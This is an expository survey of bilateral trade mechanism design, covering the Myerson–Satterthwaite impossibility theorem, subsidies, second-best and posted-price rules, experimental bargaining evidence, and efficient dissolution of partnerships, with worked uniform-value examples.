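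In the uniform example, trade at a fixed price of $1/2$ just meets the condition, with $\Lambda(x) = 0$, because the average virtual value is $1/2$ both for buyers above the price and for sellers below it. A buyer with a value of at least $1/2$ trades with probability $1/2$ and has $P_B(b) = 1/4$, and a seller with a value of at most $1/2$ has $P_S(s) = 1/4$. Under the payment formula, the buyer pays $3/8$ if both are willing to trade at the price and $1/8$ if only one is. If neither is willing, the seller pays the buyer $1/8$. A price of $1/2$, paid only when the object changes hands, gives each trader the same expected payments and is far easier to explain, so the formula is useful mainly for proving that suitable payments exist.

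### The efficient rule fails the third condition

Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value $b$ trades whenever the seller's value is lower, so $x_B(b) = F_S(b)$, which increases in $b$. A seller with value $s$ trades whenever the buyer's value is higher, so $x_S(s) = 1-F_B(s)$, which decreases in $s$. The efficient rule therefore meets the first two conditions. It must meet them because Vickrey's payments make honest reporting optimal under it.

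That leaves the budget. Myerson and Satterthwaite evaluate $\Lambda$ by direct integration, but there is a shorter way. A price $t$ lies between the two values, with the seller's below it and the buyer's above, with probability $F_S(t)(1-F_B(t))$. The gain from a sale is the length of the interval between the two values, so the first-best gains are the integral of this probability over all prices:

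$$\mathrm{GFT} = \int F_S(t)\,(1-F_B(t))\,dt.$$

Substituting $x_B = F_S$ and $x_S = 1-F_B$ into the formulas for the average rents gives the same integrand twice, once over the buyer's range of values and once over the seller's. A price that lies in both ranges thus counts once towards the gains and twice towards the rents, while a price that lies in only one range counts once towards each and cancels out. When the ranges overlap,

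$$\Lambda(x) = -\int_{\underline{b}}^{\bar{s}} F_S(t)\,(1-F_B(t))\,dt,$$

which is negative because the integrand is positive wherever the ranges overlap.

So without a subsidy, the payoffs of the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller sum to less than zero, and at least one of them will refuse to take part. The result is Corollary 1 of the 1983 paper, usually called the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem: if the interiors of the two ranges intersect, no incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside money is efficient.

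The result depends on positive densities, because the rent formulas add up slopes over every value in a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the buyer and seller each have two possible values and a fixed price is efficient.

### The uniform example

With both values uniform on $[0,1]$,

$$\Lambda(x) = -\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = -\frac16.$$

Vickrey's agency loses this $1/6$, and in the expected-externality mechanism the worst-placed traders together lose the same amount. The equation for $\Lambda$ shows that no other efficient mechanism with honest reporting can avoid the shortfall.

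A second calculation gives a test for any rule, efficient or not. Since the virtual values are $2b-1$ and $2s$,

$$\Lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}[(2b-1-2s)\,x(s,b)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(b-s-\tfrac12\right)x(s,b)\right].$$

For this to be at least zero, the difference between the buyer's and the seller's value must average at least $1/2$ across all sales. Under the efficient rule, the average is only $1/3$. That rule includes too many sales with small gains, which add little to the total gain but raise the rents of traders who could have claimed the values of the traders in those sales. The rule that allows only sales with a gain of less than $1/2$ also fails, because its average gain is below $1/2$. In the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, where a sale requires a difference of at least $1/4$, the average is exactly $1/2$, so that equilibrium just meets the condition.

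Pommey proves the impossibility differently, for two traders with the same prior, starting from a mechanism in which whoever ends up without the object receives money equal to the other trader's value. Each trader then ends up with the larger of the two values, either as the object or as money. Honesty is optimal because each wants that amount to be as large as possible. In the uniform example, the organizer pays $2/3$ on average, the mean of the larger of two draws from $[0,1]$.

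The organizer can try to recover this cost through entry charges. A buyer with value 0 expects to receive the seller's value, which averages $1/2$, and so will pay up to $1/2$ to enter. A seller with value 1 ends up with 1, the same as from keeping the object, and so will pay nothing. The charges raise $1/2$, which is $1/6$ too little. The argument holds for any shared prior with a density, because the larger of two draws exceeds a single draw on average. It also covers all other efficient mechanisms, since revenue equivalence means their expected payments can differ from these only by constants.

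### The smallest subsidy

The shortfall is also the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. In the uniform example, an outsider could run the symmetrical expected-externality mechanism, in which the worst-placed buyer and the worst-placed seller each expect to lose $1/12$, and pay each trader $1/12$ for taking part. Everyone would then join, at a total cost to the outsider of $1/6$.

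One might hope to save money by varying the subsidy with the reports, so that it goes only to traders who need it. Theorem 3 of the 1983 paper rules this out. Myerson and Satterthwaite introduce a broker who can pay or collect different amounts for each pair of reports, and show that the broker's expected loss is still at least

$$\int_{\underline{b}}^{\bar{s}} F_S(t)\,(1-F_B(t))\,dt.$$

When both traders' values have the same range, every price at which a sale is possible lies in that range. The integral then equals the first-best gains, and the rents are twice those gains. This holds for any priors with positive densities on that range, even if the two priors differ.

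The rents are this large because a buyer with the lowest value never trades and so adds nothing to the gains. The rent of a buyer with value $b$ is the integral of $F_S$ up to $b$, which equals the entire expected gain from trading with this buyer. In the uniform example, trade with a buyer whose value is 0.5 creates an expected gain of 0.125, and the buyer must receive all of it. The same is true of every seller, so the buyer and the seller must each receive the entire expected gain from trade.

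The subsidy is smaller relative to the gains when the ranges overlap only partly. Suppose the seller's value is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the buyer's is uniform on $[d, d+1]$.

| Buyer's range | Chance that a sale is worthwhile | First-best gains | Rents | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,\,1]$ | 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| $[0.5,\,1.5]$ | 87.5% | 0.521 | 0.792 | 0.271 |
| $[0.9,\,1.9]$ | 99.5% | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
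| $[1,\,2]$ | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Raising the buyer's range by half a unit makes a sale worthwhile for seven pairs in eight, yet the subsidy goes up, because the rents grow by more than the gains. With $d = 0.9$, only one pair in 200 has nothing to gain from a sale, but ensuring that every worthwhile sale happens still requires a subsidy equal to a tenth of the gains. A fixed price of 0.95 would need no subsidy and would forgo gains of only 0.043. The theorem concerns exact efficiency, and securing the last few worthwhile sales can require a subsidy much larger than the gains from those sales.

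In the last row, the ranges no longer overlap, and a price of 1 is acceptable to everyone. If there is a gap between the ranges, prices inside it lie in neither range, so they count towards the gains but not towards the rents. The budget surplus is then positive and equals the width of the gap. For example, with the seller's value between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3, an outsider could buy at 1, sell at 2 and keep 1 every time. (If even the buyer's highest value is below the seller's lowest, the efficient rule never calls for a sale and is trivially implementable.)

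The outside subsidy may also be limited. Bei and colleagues fix its size and study what share of the first-best gains from trade it can guarantee.

### How far the deficit can exceed its average

The 1983 theorem determines only the average subsidy. A public agency or trading platform may also need to know how much it could lose on a single pair of traders. In *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) find the smallest possible worst-case deficit for efficient mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and participation is voluntary at the interim stage. They assume that both traders' values have the same range.

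If honesty need only be optimal on average, the worst-case deficit can equal the average deficit. In the uniform example, the expected-externality mechanism with an added payment of $1/12$ to each trader runs a deficit of exactly $1/6$ for every pair of reports. Vickrey's scheme has the same average deficit, but its deficit is zero half the time and reaches 1 when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's is 0.

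Between these extremes, a designer can add Groves's extra charges, $h_B(s)$ and $h_S(b)$, to Vickrey's payments, as long as each averages zero or less. The deficit for a pair of reports is then

$$(b-s)^+ - h_B(s) - h_S(b),$$

where $(b-s)^+$ is $b-s$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Le and colleagues prove that the lowest ceiling on this deficit is

$$\delta^* = \int_0^1 \min\{F_S(p),\ 1-F_B(p)\}\,dp,$$

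with the common range of values scaled to $[0,1]$. The average deficit has the product of the two probabilities in place of their minimum. In the uniform example, the ceiling is $1/4$ and the average remains $1/6$.

The ceiling $\delta^*$ equals the gains from trade per buyer in a market with equal, very large numbers of buyers and sellers drawn from the same priors. Trade in that market takes place at the price $p^*$ where the share of buyers willing to buy equals the share of sellers willing to sell. With uniform values, the price is $1/2$, half of the buyers trade, and the average gain per sale is $1/2$, so $\delta^* = 1/4$.

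The mechanism that attains the ceiling uses this price as a reference point, and its inventors call it the competitive pivot mechanism. It charges the buyer the amount by which the seller's value falls short of $p^*$, if it does, minus the average of that amount. It charges the seller the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds $p^*$, again minus the average. With uniform values,

$$h_B(s) = \left(\tfrac12 - s\right)^+ - \tfrac18, \qquad h_S(b) = \left(b-\tfrac12\right)^+ - \tfrac18.$$

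A buyer lucky enough to face a low-value seller pays more than under Vickrey's scheme, while one who faces a high-value seller receives compensation. If $s = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, the buyer pays 0.375 and the seller receives 0.625, so the deficit is 0.25, compared with 0.7 under Vickrey's scheme. If $s = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, there is no sale, but the organizer pays each trader 0.125, so the deficit is again 0.25. For some other pairs of values, the organizer makes money.

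The deficit never exceeds $1/4$ because the gain from a sale cannot exceed the sum of the two traders' gains measured from any reference price:

$$(b-s)^+ \ \le\ \left(b-\tfrac12\right)^+ + \left(\tfrac12-s\right)^+.$$

The charges collect the right-hand side and refund a constant $1/4$, so the deficit is at most $1/4$.

The pairs in which $b = 1-s$ are enough to show that no other charges can do better. Both $s$ and $b$ run over $[0,1]$ in these pairs, so each charge still averages zero or less. The gains from trade average $1/4$ over these pairs, so the deficit averages at least $1/4$ and must reach $1/4$ for at least one pair. The general proof also matches the highest-value buyers with the lowest-value sellers, the pairing that makes the average gains largest.

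The ceiling also limits what traders can gain by colluding. If they tell the joint lie that makes Vickrey's agency lose 1, the agency loses only $1/4$ under the competitive pivot mechanism, which is the most it can lose from any pair of reports. The traders may still have reason to collude, so the average loss could rise above $1/6$.

Le and colleagues also consider traders who commit before they learn their values. The organizer can then charge each trader an average of up to the full first-best gains, in addition to the charges above. Efficient trade with honesty as a dominant strategy is possible without ever running a deficit if and only if twice the first-best gains are at least $\delta^*$. The uniform example meets this condition, since $2 \times 1/6$ exceeds $1/4$, and the organizer can guarantee a surplus of at least $1/12$ whatever the traders report. The condition holds whenever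 the buyer's average value is at least as high as the seller's.

The condition can fail when sales are rarely worthwhile. If the buyer's value is the lower of two uniform draws and the seller's is the higher of two others, twice the first-best gains are $1/15$, which is less than $\delta^* = 1/12$. An organizer who insists on dominant strategies must then accept losses on some pairs, even though the traders sign up before they know their values.

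With more traders, the efficient rule matches the highest-value buyers with the lowest-value sellers as long as each trade yields a gain. With $n$ buyers and $n$ sellers whose values are all uniform on $[0,1]$, the average subsidy for the whole market rises from $1/6$ for a single pair towards $1/4$ as $n$ grows. But the number of sales grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so the subsidy per sale tends to zero. Le and colleagues show that the lowest ceiling on the total deficit also approaches $1/4$, and that the difference between this ceiling and the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

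## The best rule that can be implemented, 1983 to 2021

If the traders' ranges of values overlap and no outsider pays, some worthwhile sales cannot happen. In the same 1983 paper, Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out which sales to give up by looking for the rule with the largest gains among all those that meet their three conditions. Economists call these gains the second best.

### Which sales to give up

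The problem is to choose $x$ to maximize $\mathbb{E}[(b-s)\,x(s,b)]$, subject to $x_B$ increasing, $x_S$ decreasing and $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$. It helps to set the first two constraints aside for a moment. Each sale then has two effects: it adds $b-s$ to the gains, and it changes the budget surplus by the difference between the two virtual values, which may be negative. The standard method for such problems puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of surplus and maximizes

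$$\mathrm{GFT}(x) + \lambda\,\Lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left((1+\lambda)(b-s) - \lambda\,\frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)} - \lambda\,\frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)}\right)x(s,b)\right].$$

Dividing the bracket by $1+\lambda$ and writing $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ gives the rule. The object changes hands when

$$b - \alpha\,\frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)} \ \ge\ s + \alpha\,\frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)}.$$

Each side is a trader's value, partly corrected for information rents. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no correction and the rule is efficient. With $\alpha = 1$ the two sides are the virtual values, and only sales that add to the budget surplus go ahead.

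The best weight is the one at which $\Lambda$ is zero. As $\alpha$ rises, some sales no longer take place. Each of these sales was reducing the surplus, because if the buyer's side is below the seller's with part of the correction, it is even further below with the full correction. So $\Lambda$ rises with $\alpha$. It is negative at $\alpha = 0$, by the impossibility theorem, and at least zero at $\alpha = 1$. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that it also changes continuously, so it must reach zero somewhere in between.

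No other rule can do better. Let $x^*$ be the rule with this weight and $y$ any rule with $\Lambda(y) \ge 0$. Then

$$\mathrm{GFT}(y) \ \le\ \mathrm{GFT}(y) + \lambda\Lambda(y) \ \le\ \mathrm{GFT}(x^*) + \lambda\Lambda(x^*) \ =\ \mathrm{GFT}(x^*).$$

The middle step holds because $x^*$ maximizes the weighted sum, and the last because $\Lambda(x^*) = 0$.

In the uniform example, the partly corrected values are $(1+\alpha)b - \alpha$ and $(1+\alpha)s$, so a sale requires $b - s$ to be at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Call this threshold $k$. Under such a rule, the gain per sale averages $(1+2k)/3$, and $\Lambda = 0$ requires an average of $1/2$. Hence $k = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 1/3$. A sale takes place with probability $9/32$, and the expected gains are

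$$\frac{9}{32} \times \frac12 = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141,$$

which is $27/32$ of the first best, or about 84%. The rule gives up 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, and together they account for only 16% of the total.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is $1/2$ here, so a small outside subsidy would raise the gains from trade by half its amount. Further increases in the subsidy add less. A subsidy of $1/6$, enough for fully efficient trade, raises the gains by only 0.026, or about 16 cents per dollar of subsidy. For a subsidy to be worthwhile, the costs of taxation that worried Vickrey would have to be smaller than these gains.

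### When higher values have lower virtual values

The rule also satisfies the monotonicity constraints if each trader's virtual value increases with the trader's own value, as Myerson and Satterthwaite assume. The partly corrected values then increase too, so a buyer with a higher value trades with every seller that a lower-value buyer would trade with. The assumption holds for uniform distributions and bell curves.

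When buyers' values are clustered, virtual values may not always increase with values. Suppose 80% of buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and $1/2$, and the other 20% have values spread evenly between $1/2$ and 1. The buyer's virtual value rises to 0.375 just below $1/2$ and then drops to 0, because just above $1/2$ there are far fewer buyers to sell to but almost as many higher-value buyers who must receive rent. (The density jumps at $1/2$, which the 1983 model excludes, but a steep slope would have the same effect.) With $\alpha = 1$, a seller with a virtual value of 0.2 would sell to a buyer with value 0.49 but not to one with value 0.51, so the second buyer would claim a value of 0.49.

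Myerson had solved this problem for auctions in 1981 with a procedure called ironing. The designer picks an interval around the drop and gives every buyer in it the interval's average virtual value, so they all have the same chance of trade. The interval starts and ends where the curve equals that average. In this example, the interval runs from 0.4375 to 0.625 and the average is 0.25. For the second-best rule, the designer irons the partly corrected values instead.

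### Splitting the difference

The second-best rule depends on the priors through $F_S$, $F_B$ and their densities. In the uniform example, Chatterjee and Samuelson's simple game, in which the traders split the difference between their offers, is enough to implement it.

Suppose the seller asks for $\tfrac23 s + \tfrac14$, so that the asking price is uniform between $1/4$ and $11/12$. A buyer with value $b$ who raises an offer $\beta$ slightly gains some additional sales, each worth $b - \beta$. But the buyer also pays half of the increase on every sale that would have happened anyway, and the chance of those is proportional to $\beta - \tfrac14$. The two effects balance when

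$$b - \beta = \tfrac12\left(\beta - \tfrac14\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}.$$

The same calculation for the seller, against buyers who follow this formula, gives back $\tfrac23 s + \tfrac14$. These offers therefore form an equilibrium, and the buyer's offer reaches the seller's exactly when $b - s \ge 1/4$. (Buyers with values below $1/4$ offer more than the object is worth to them, but at no risk, since no seller asks for less than $1/4$.)

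Since that is the second-best rule, no other bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with larger gains, as long as the traders can refuse to take part and nobody subsidizes them. Yet the rules of the game don't refer to the priors.

The match depends on the symmetry of the example. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, consider a seller whose value is uniform between 0 and 100 and a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 200. In the corresponding equilibrium of the game, they trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50. Solving $\Lambda(x) = 0$ for these priors gives a threshold of about 42 for the second-best rule. Average gains are 52.1 in the equilibrium, 53.9 under the second-best rule and 58.3 under the efficient rule. The game falls short because it leaves a gain for a trader who would take part without it. A seller with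 value 100, the least favourably placed, can still sell at 116.67 to any buyer with a value above 150, and so expects to gain about 4. A better mechanism would use that money to make more sales possible.

Even in the symmetric case, the traders may play one of the game's less efficient equilibria. Two papers from 1989, one by Wolfgang Leininger, Peter Linhart and Roy Radner and the other by Satterthwaite and Steven Williams, described many of these equilibria. There is a simple one for any price $p$ between 0 and 1. Sellers with values below $p$ ask for $p$ and the others ask for 1, while buyers with values above $p$ offer $p$ and the others offer 0. Neither side can do better given what the other does. In the uniform example the gains are $p(1-p)/2$, which is at most $1/8$ and close to zero if $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

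### What people do in the laboratory

Since theory does not select an equilibrium, economists turned to experiments. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which subjects bargained with sealed offers. The subjects captured a large part of the available gains, and their behaviour was broadly consistent with the equilibrium in which offers are linear in the trader's value. *Unilateral Face-to-face Communication in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Schmidt and Zultan) reports that anonymous traders in Radner and Schotter's experiments obtained 92% of the first-best gains, and traders who talked face to face obtained over 99%.

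With identical uniform priors, no equilibrium yields more than 84% of the possible gains from trade, so both figures would be above the limit. For the anonymous traders, a lucky draw of values might explain some of the excess, since the limit applies only on average. Traders can also exceed it by exaggerating less than would be most profitable for them.

Talking seems to have such an effect. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that traders who could communicate before making offers did better than they could in any equilibrium, especially when they met in person. They often agreed on a price that reflected both their values, and then both named it. This is consistent with the 1983 theorem, which covers conversations as well as sealed offers but assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them.

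The good fit of the linear equilibrium is weaker evidence than it appears. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that cruder reasoning produces the same average offers. A buyer who thinks every asking price between 0 and 1 equally likely should offer $\tfrac23 b$. A buyer who expects the seller to reason this way should offer $\tfrac23 b + \tfrac19$. If a quarter of buyers are of the first kind and three quarters of the second, the average offer is $\tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}$, as in the linear equilibrium, although neither group is playing it.

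To separate the two explanations, Possajennikov and Saran used values for which the game has a fully efficient equilibrium, one in which every worthwhile sale goes through. The seller's value was equally likely to be 10 or 70, and the buyer's was equally likely to be 30 or 90. In the efficient equilibrium, a seller with value 10 and a buyer with value 30 both name 30, while a seller with value 70 and a buyer with value 90 both name 70. But the incentives to play this way are weak, because a seller with value 10 earns 30 on average by naming 30 and would earn the same by naming 70.

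The subjects did not reach full efficiency. In some sessions the experimenters added computerized traders who always named their true value. In theory this eliminates the efficient equilibrium, but efficiency was no lower than before. Face-to-face conversation helped, but some subjects still misstated their values and some worthwhile sales failed. Possajennikov and Saran conclude that low levels of strategic reasoning, combined with learning from experience, describe the play better than equilibrium.

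People may also keep bargaining hard when honesty would serve them better. Parco and Murphy tested a bonus, proposed by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, that adds half the difference between the two offers to each trader's earnings from a sale. The buyer then earns their value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earns the buyer's offer minus their own value. These are the payoffs in Vickrey's scheme, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Forty students played fifty rounds each, with a random anonymous partner every time. The instructions stated plainly that a trader's own offer affected only whether a sale took place, not how much the trader earned from it. The students still kept shading their offers, as others had in an earlier experiment with less transparent instructions.

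### A broker who keeps the profit

The second-best rule is meant for a designer who wants the traders to gain as much as possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the only channel for trade and wants to maximize profit. The most a broker can expect to keep from a rule $x$ is $\Lambda(x)$, so the broker should allow exactly the sales that add to $\Lambda(x)$. If the virtual values are increasing, this is the rule with $\alpha = 1$.

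The broker charges the buyer the lowest value they could have reported and still bought the object, given the seller's report. The broker pays the seller the highest value they could have reported and still sold it, given the buyer's report. As in Vickrey's scheme, no trader's report affects their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

In the uniform example, the buyer and seller trade when $b - s \ge \tfrac12$, with the buyer paying $s + \tfrac12$ and the seller receiving $b - \tfrac12$. Trade occurs with probability $1/8$ and yields an average gain of $2/3$, so the expected gains are $1/12$, half the first-best gains. The broker keeps $1 - (b-s)$ on each sale, which averages $1/3$, for an expected profit of $1/24$. The traders share the other $1/24$. The broker earns the most on sales where $b - s = \tfrac12$ and nothing when $b = 1$ and $s = 0$, because the traders with the most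 to gain also require the largest rents.

A broker could instead announce one price for buying and a higher one for selling. In the uniform example, the best such prices are $1/3$ and $2/3$, which yield a profit of $1/27$, not much below $1/24$. Fixed prices can fall much further short when values are correlated. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely pairs of values. Either the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is $1/2$, or the seller's is slightly above 0 and the buyer's is 1. The seller's report reveals the buyer's value, and a broker who uses it earns about $3/4$ on average. With fixed prices, the broker earns at most $1/2$, either by selling at $1/2$ every time or by selling at 1 half the time.

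Di Gregorio and colleagues mainly study brokers who do not know the priors and must learn from a long series of traders. If each pair comes from the same unknown distribution, their algorithm's total shortfall against the best mechanism after $T$ pairs grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the shortfall per pair shrinks towards zero. If an adversary chooses the values instead, no algorithm can guarantee more than two thirds of the best mechanism's profit in the long run.

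### Posted prices

The broker's kind of payment also works for the second-best rule. In the uniform example, let the buyer pay $s + \tfrac14$ and the seller receive $b - \tfrac14$ whenever $b - s \ge \tfrac14$. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and neither trader ever regrets a sale. A banker covers the difference and loses $b - s - \tfrac12$ on each sale, which ranges from a profit of $\tfrac14$ to a loss of $\tfrac12$ and averages zero.

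The split-the-difference equilibrium achieves the same gains without a banker or regrets, but it requires the traders to have correct beliefs about each other. Hagerty and Rogerson's 1987 theorem shows that no mechanism has the advantages of both. If honesty must be a dominant strategy, no trader may ever lose, and the budget must balance for every pair of reports, then the only possible mechanisms are posted prices that do not depend on the reports.

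Under a rule without lotteries, no money can change hands if there is no sale, since whoever paid would lose. If there is a sale, the price the buyer pays cannot depend on the buyer's report, or the buyer would choose whichever report made the purchase cheapest. Likewise, the price the seller receives cannot depend on the seller's report. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price can depend on neither report and must be fixed in advance.

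If $(s,b)$ and $(s',b')$ are any two pairs of values that trade, dominant-strategy honesty requires that the pair made up of the lower seller's value and the higher buyer's value trade too. Moving from either original pair to this one, one report at a time, never changes the price, so all sales take place at a single price $p$. A seller with a value above $p$ or a buyer with a value below $p$ would lose from a sale. Everyone else must be able to trade, because a buyer with a value above $p$ who missed out could gain by reporting the value of a buyer who trades, and likewise for sellers.

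When lotteries are allowed, the price may be random, as long as its distribution does not depend on the reports. Hagerty and Rogerson proved this version for several broad classes of rules. Randomizing cannot raise the expected gains above those at the best single price, because the result is an average of the expected gains at the possible prices.

In the uniform example, the expected gains at a price $p$ are again $p(1-p)/2$, so the best price is $1/2$, which yields eight ninths of the second-best gains. At this price, a seller with value 0.55 cannot sell to a buyer with value 0.95, although the gain would be 0.4, while a seller with value 0.45 sells to a buyer with value 0.55 for a gain of 0.1.

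| Rule (uniform example) | Trade when | Chance of a sale | Gains | Share of first best | Outsider's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | $b > s$ | 50% | 0.167 | 100% | −0.167 |
| Second best | $b - s \ge 1/4$ | 28% | 0.141 | 84% | 0 |
| Best posted price | $s \le 1/2 \le b$ | 25% | 0.125 | 75% | 0 |
| Profit-seeking broker | $b - s \ge 1/2$ | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% | 0.042 |

The percentages are specific to this example, and other priors can lower them.

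### Wasting money or the object

All these rules leave the object intact with one of the traders, but withholding or damaging it can sometimes improve incentives. *Can Withholding or Damage Improve Welfare in Bilateral Trade Mechanisms?* (Manea and Maskin, 2020) begins with a seller who has no use for an object that is worth 3 or 7 to the buyer, with equal probability. To maximize revenue, the seller charges 7 and sells half the time, so the total benefit averages 3.5. If damage lowered the higher value from 7 to 5, the seller would charge 3 and always sell, and the average total benefit would rise to 4.

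Here the seller sets the price to maximize revenue. Manea and Maskin asked whether waste can still help when the designer already uses the mechanism that is best for the two traders together. They assumed that each trader's value is drawn independently from a finite list.

Burning money never helps. The designer could instead pay the seller the money that would be burned, reduce all of that seller's receipts by the average of these extra payments, and give the saving to the buyer as a lump sum. This leaves incentives unchanged and makes the buyer better off.

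Withholding the object from both traders doesn't help either. When virtual values are increasing, this follows from the Lagrangian, because taking the object from a seller costs the designer $s + \alpha F_S(s)/f_S(s)$ and destroying it brings nothing in return. Manea and Maskin's proof doesn't assume increasing virtual values, and the difficult part is handling the monotonicity constraints.

Suppose an optimal mechanism sometimes destroys the object when the buyer's value is $b$ and the seller's is $s$. Letting the seller keep it a little more often and paying the seller correspondingly less would be an improvement, but it is infeasible if the seller with the next higher value has exactly the same chance of keeping the object. A higher-value seller must keep the object at least as often as a lower-value one.

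Manea and Maskin get around the problem by passing the change along to another seller. Let $s'$ be the highest seller's value with the same chance of keeping the object as $s$. If all values are equally likely, the designer shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ as follows, for a suitable second buyer's value $b'$:

| | Seller's value $s$ | Seller's value $s'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value $b$ | seller keeps $+\varepsilon$, destroyed $-\varepsilon$ | no change |
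| Buyer's value $b'$ | seller keeps $-\varepsilon$, buyer gets $+\varepsilon$ | seller keeps $+\varepsilon$, buyer gets $-\varepsilon$ |

Averaged over the other side, the seller with value $s$ keeps the object, and both buyers get it, as often as before. Only the seller with value $s'$ keeps it more often. This seller either has the highest value on the list or has a strictly lower chance of keeping the object than the next seller up, so a small enough increase preserves monotonicity. The designer pays this seller less, by the amount the extra chance is worth to them, and gives the saving to the buyer. Posing as $s'$ becomes slightly more attractive to the next seller up, but that seller strictly preferred honesty before the change and still does if the change is small enough.

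A suitable $b'$ always exists. When the buyer's value is $b$, the seller with value $s'$ must always keep the object, because otherwise a simpler swap would improve the mechanism. The seller with value $s$ keeps it less often at $b$. Since the two sellers keep it equally often on average, the seller with value $s$ must keep it more often than the other at some other buyer's value $b'$.

Damaging the object for the buyer is no better than destroying it. If damage lowers some buyers' values, the designer could leave the object intact and randomly give those buyers the same terms as buyers who already have the lower value. The same sales would go through, and the object would be worth more to its buyers.

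Damaging the object when the seller keeps it, by contrast, can reduce the seller's information rent. A low-value seller who poses as a high-value one keeps the object more often. If damage makes the object worth less to the low-value seller, he gains less by posing, and the designer can use the reduced rent to make more sales possible.

In Manea and Maskin's example, the buyer's value is 1 or 4 and the seller's is 0.4 or 3, all equally likely. When the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 1, the second-best mechanism completes the sale only five times in six. The object is worth 2.975 on average to whoever ends up with it. If damage makes the object worthless to the low-value seller, that seller always sells, and the average rises to 3. The damage loses no value, because the only seller it affects never keeps the object. The seller would also agree to this, since the sale brings in at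 least 1.5 on average, compared with 0.4 from keeping the undamaged object.

In the same example, a small amount of damage may do harm. If the low-value seller's value is above about 0.45, reducing that value slightly loses more when the sale fails than it adds through extra sales, although reducing it to zero would still help.

The example requires damage that lowers the object's value to the low-value seller but not to the high-value one. Manea and Maskin prove that damage cannot help if it lowers the object's value to a higher-value seller by at least as much as to a lower-value seller, provided that every seller may refuse to take part and keep the object intact. The designer would then have to compensate the highest-value seller for the risk of being left with a damaged object, which costs at least as much as the designer saves on the other sellers' rents.

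## Shared ownership and several assets, 1987 to 2026

The calculations so far assume that one trader initially owns the whole object and the other owns none of it. But business partners, divorcing couples and heirs each already own part of the asset that one of them will keep. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that co-owners can often pass the asset to whoever values it most, with voluntary participation and no outside money, as long as nobody's share is too large.

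### A partner who may buy or sell

Suppose two partners own shares $r$ and $1-r$ of an object. Each has a private value for the whole object, drawn independently from the same prior $F$. A partner with share $r$ and value $v$ who refuses to take part keeps that share, which is worth $rv$. The efficient rule gives the whole object to the partner with the higher value, so a partner with value $v$ receives it with probability $F(v)$.

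As in the sale between a buyer and a seller, honest reporting requires a partner's expected payoff to rise with $v$ at a rate equal to the chance of getting the object, $F(v)$. The value of staying out rises at the rate $r$, so the net gain from taking part changes at the rate $F(v) - r$. This rate is negative for low values and positive for high ones, so the partner for whom $F(v) = r$ gains least. If both values are uniform on $[0,1]$, that partner's value is $r$.

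This worst-off partner expects to end with the share they started with, on average. A partner with a higher value expects to buy and is tempted to understate the object's value, while one with a lower value expects to sell and is tempted to overstate it. At $v = r$ the two temptations cancel, so the mechanism does not have to pay this partner anything for honesty. The seller ($r = 1$) and the buyer ($r = 0$) of the 1983 theorem are the limiting cases, where the worst-off seller has the highest possible value and the worst-off buyer has the lowest.

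### How large a share can be

In the uniform example, a partner with value $v$ must receive an information rent of

$$\int_r^v (t-r)\,dt = \frac{(v-r)^2}{2},$$

which grows with the distance from the worst-off value. If $r = 1$, that distance can be as large as 1, but if $r = 1/2$ it never exceeds $1/2$. Averaged over all values, the rent is $[r^3 + (1-r)^3]/6$, and the average is the same for the partner with share $1-r$.

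The gains from trade do not depend on the shares. The object is worth $1/2$ on average in the hands of either partner and $2/3$ in the hands of whichever values it more, so reallocation adds $1/6$. Subtracting both partners' rents gives the budget surplus:

$$\Lambda(r) = \frac16 - \frac{r^3+(1-r)^3}{3} = \frac13 - \frac{r^2+(1-r)^2}{2}.$$

Efficient reallocation is feasible if and only if this is at least zero, which means

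$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 \le \frac23.$$

The condition holds for $r$ between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Larger share | Gains | Rents | Budget surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 70% | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.043 |
| 79% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.243 | −0.077 |
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.167 |

Sole ownership again gives a deficit of $1/6$. With equal shares, the rents are a quarter as large, leaving a surplus of $1/12$ that the partners can divide.

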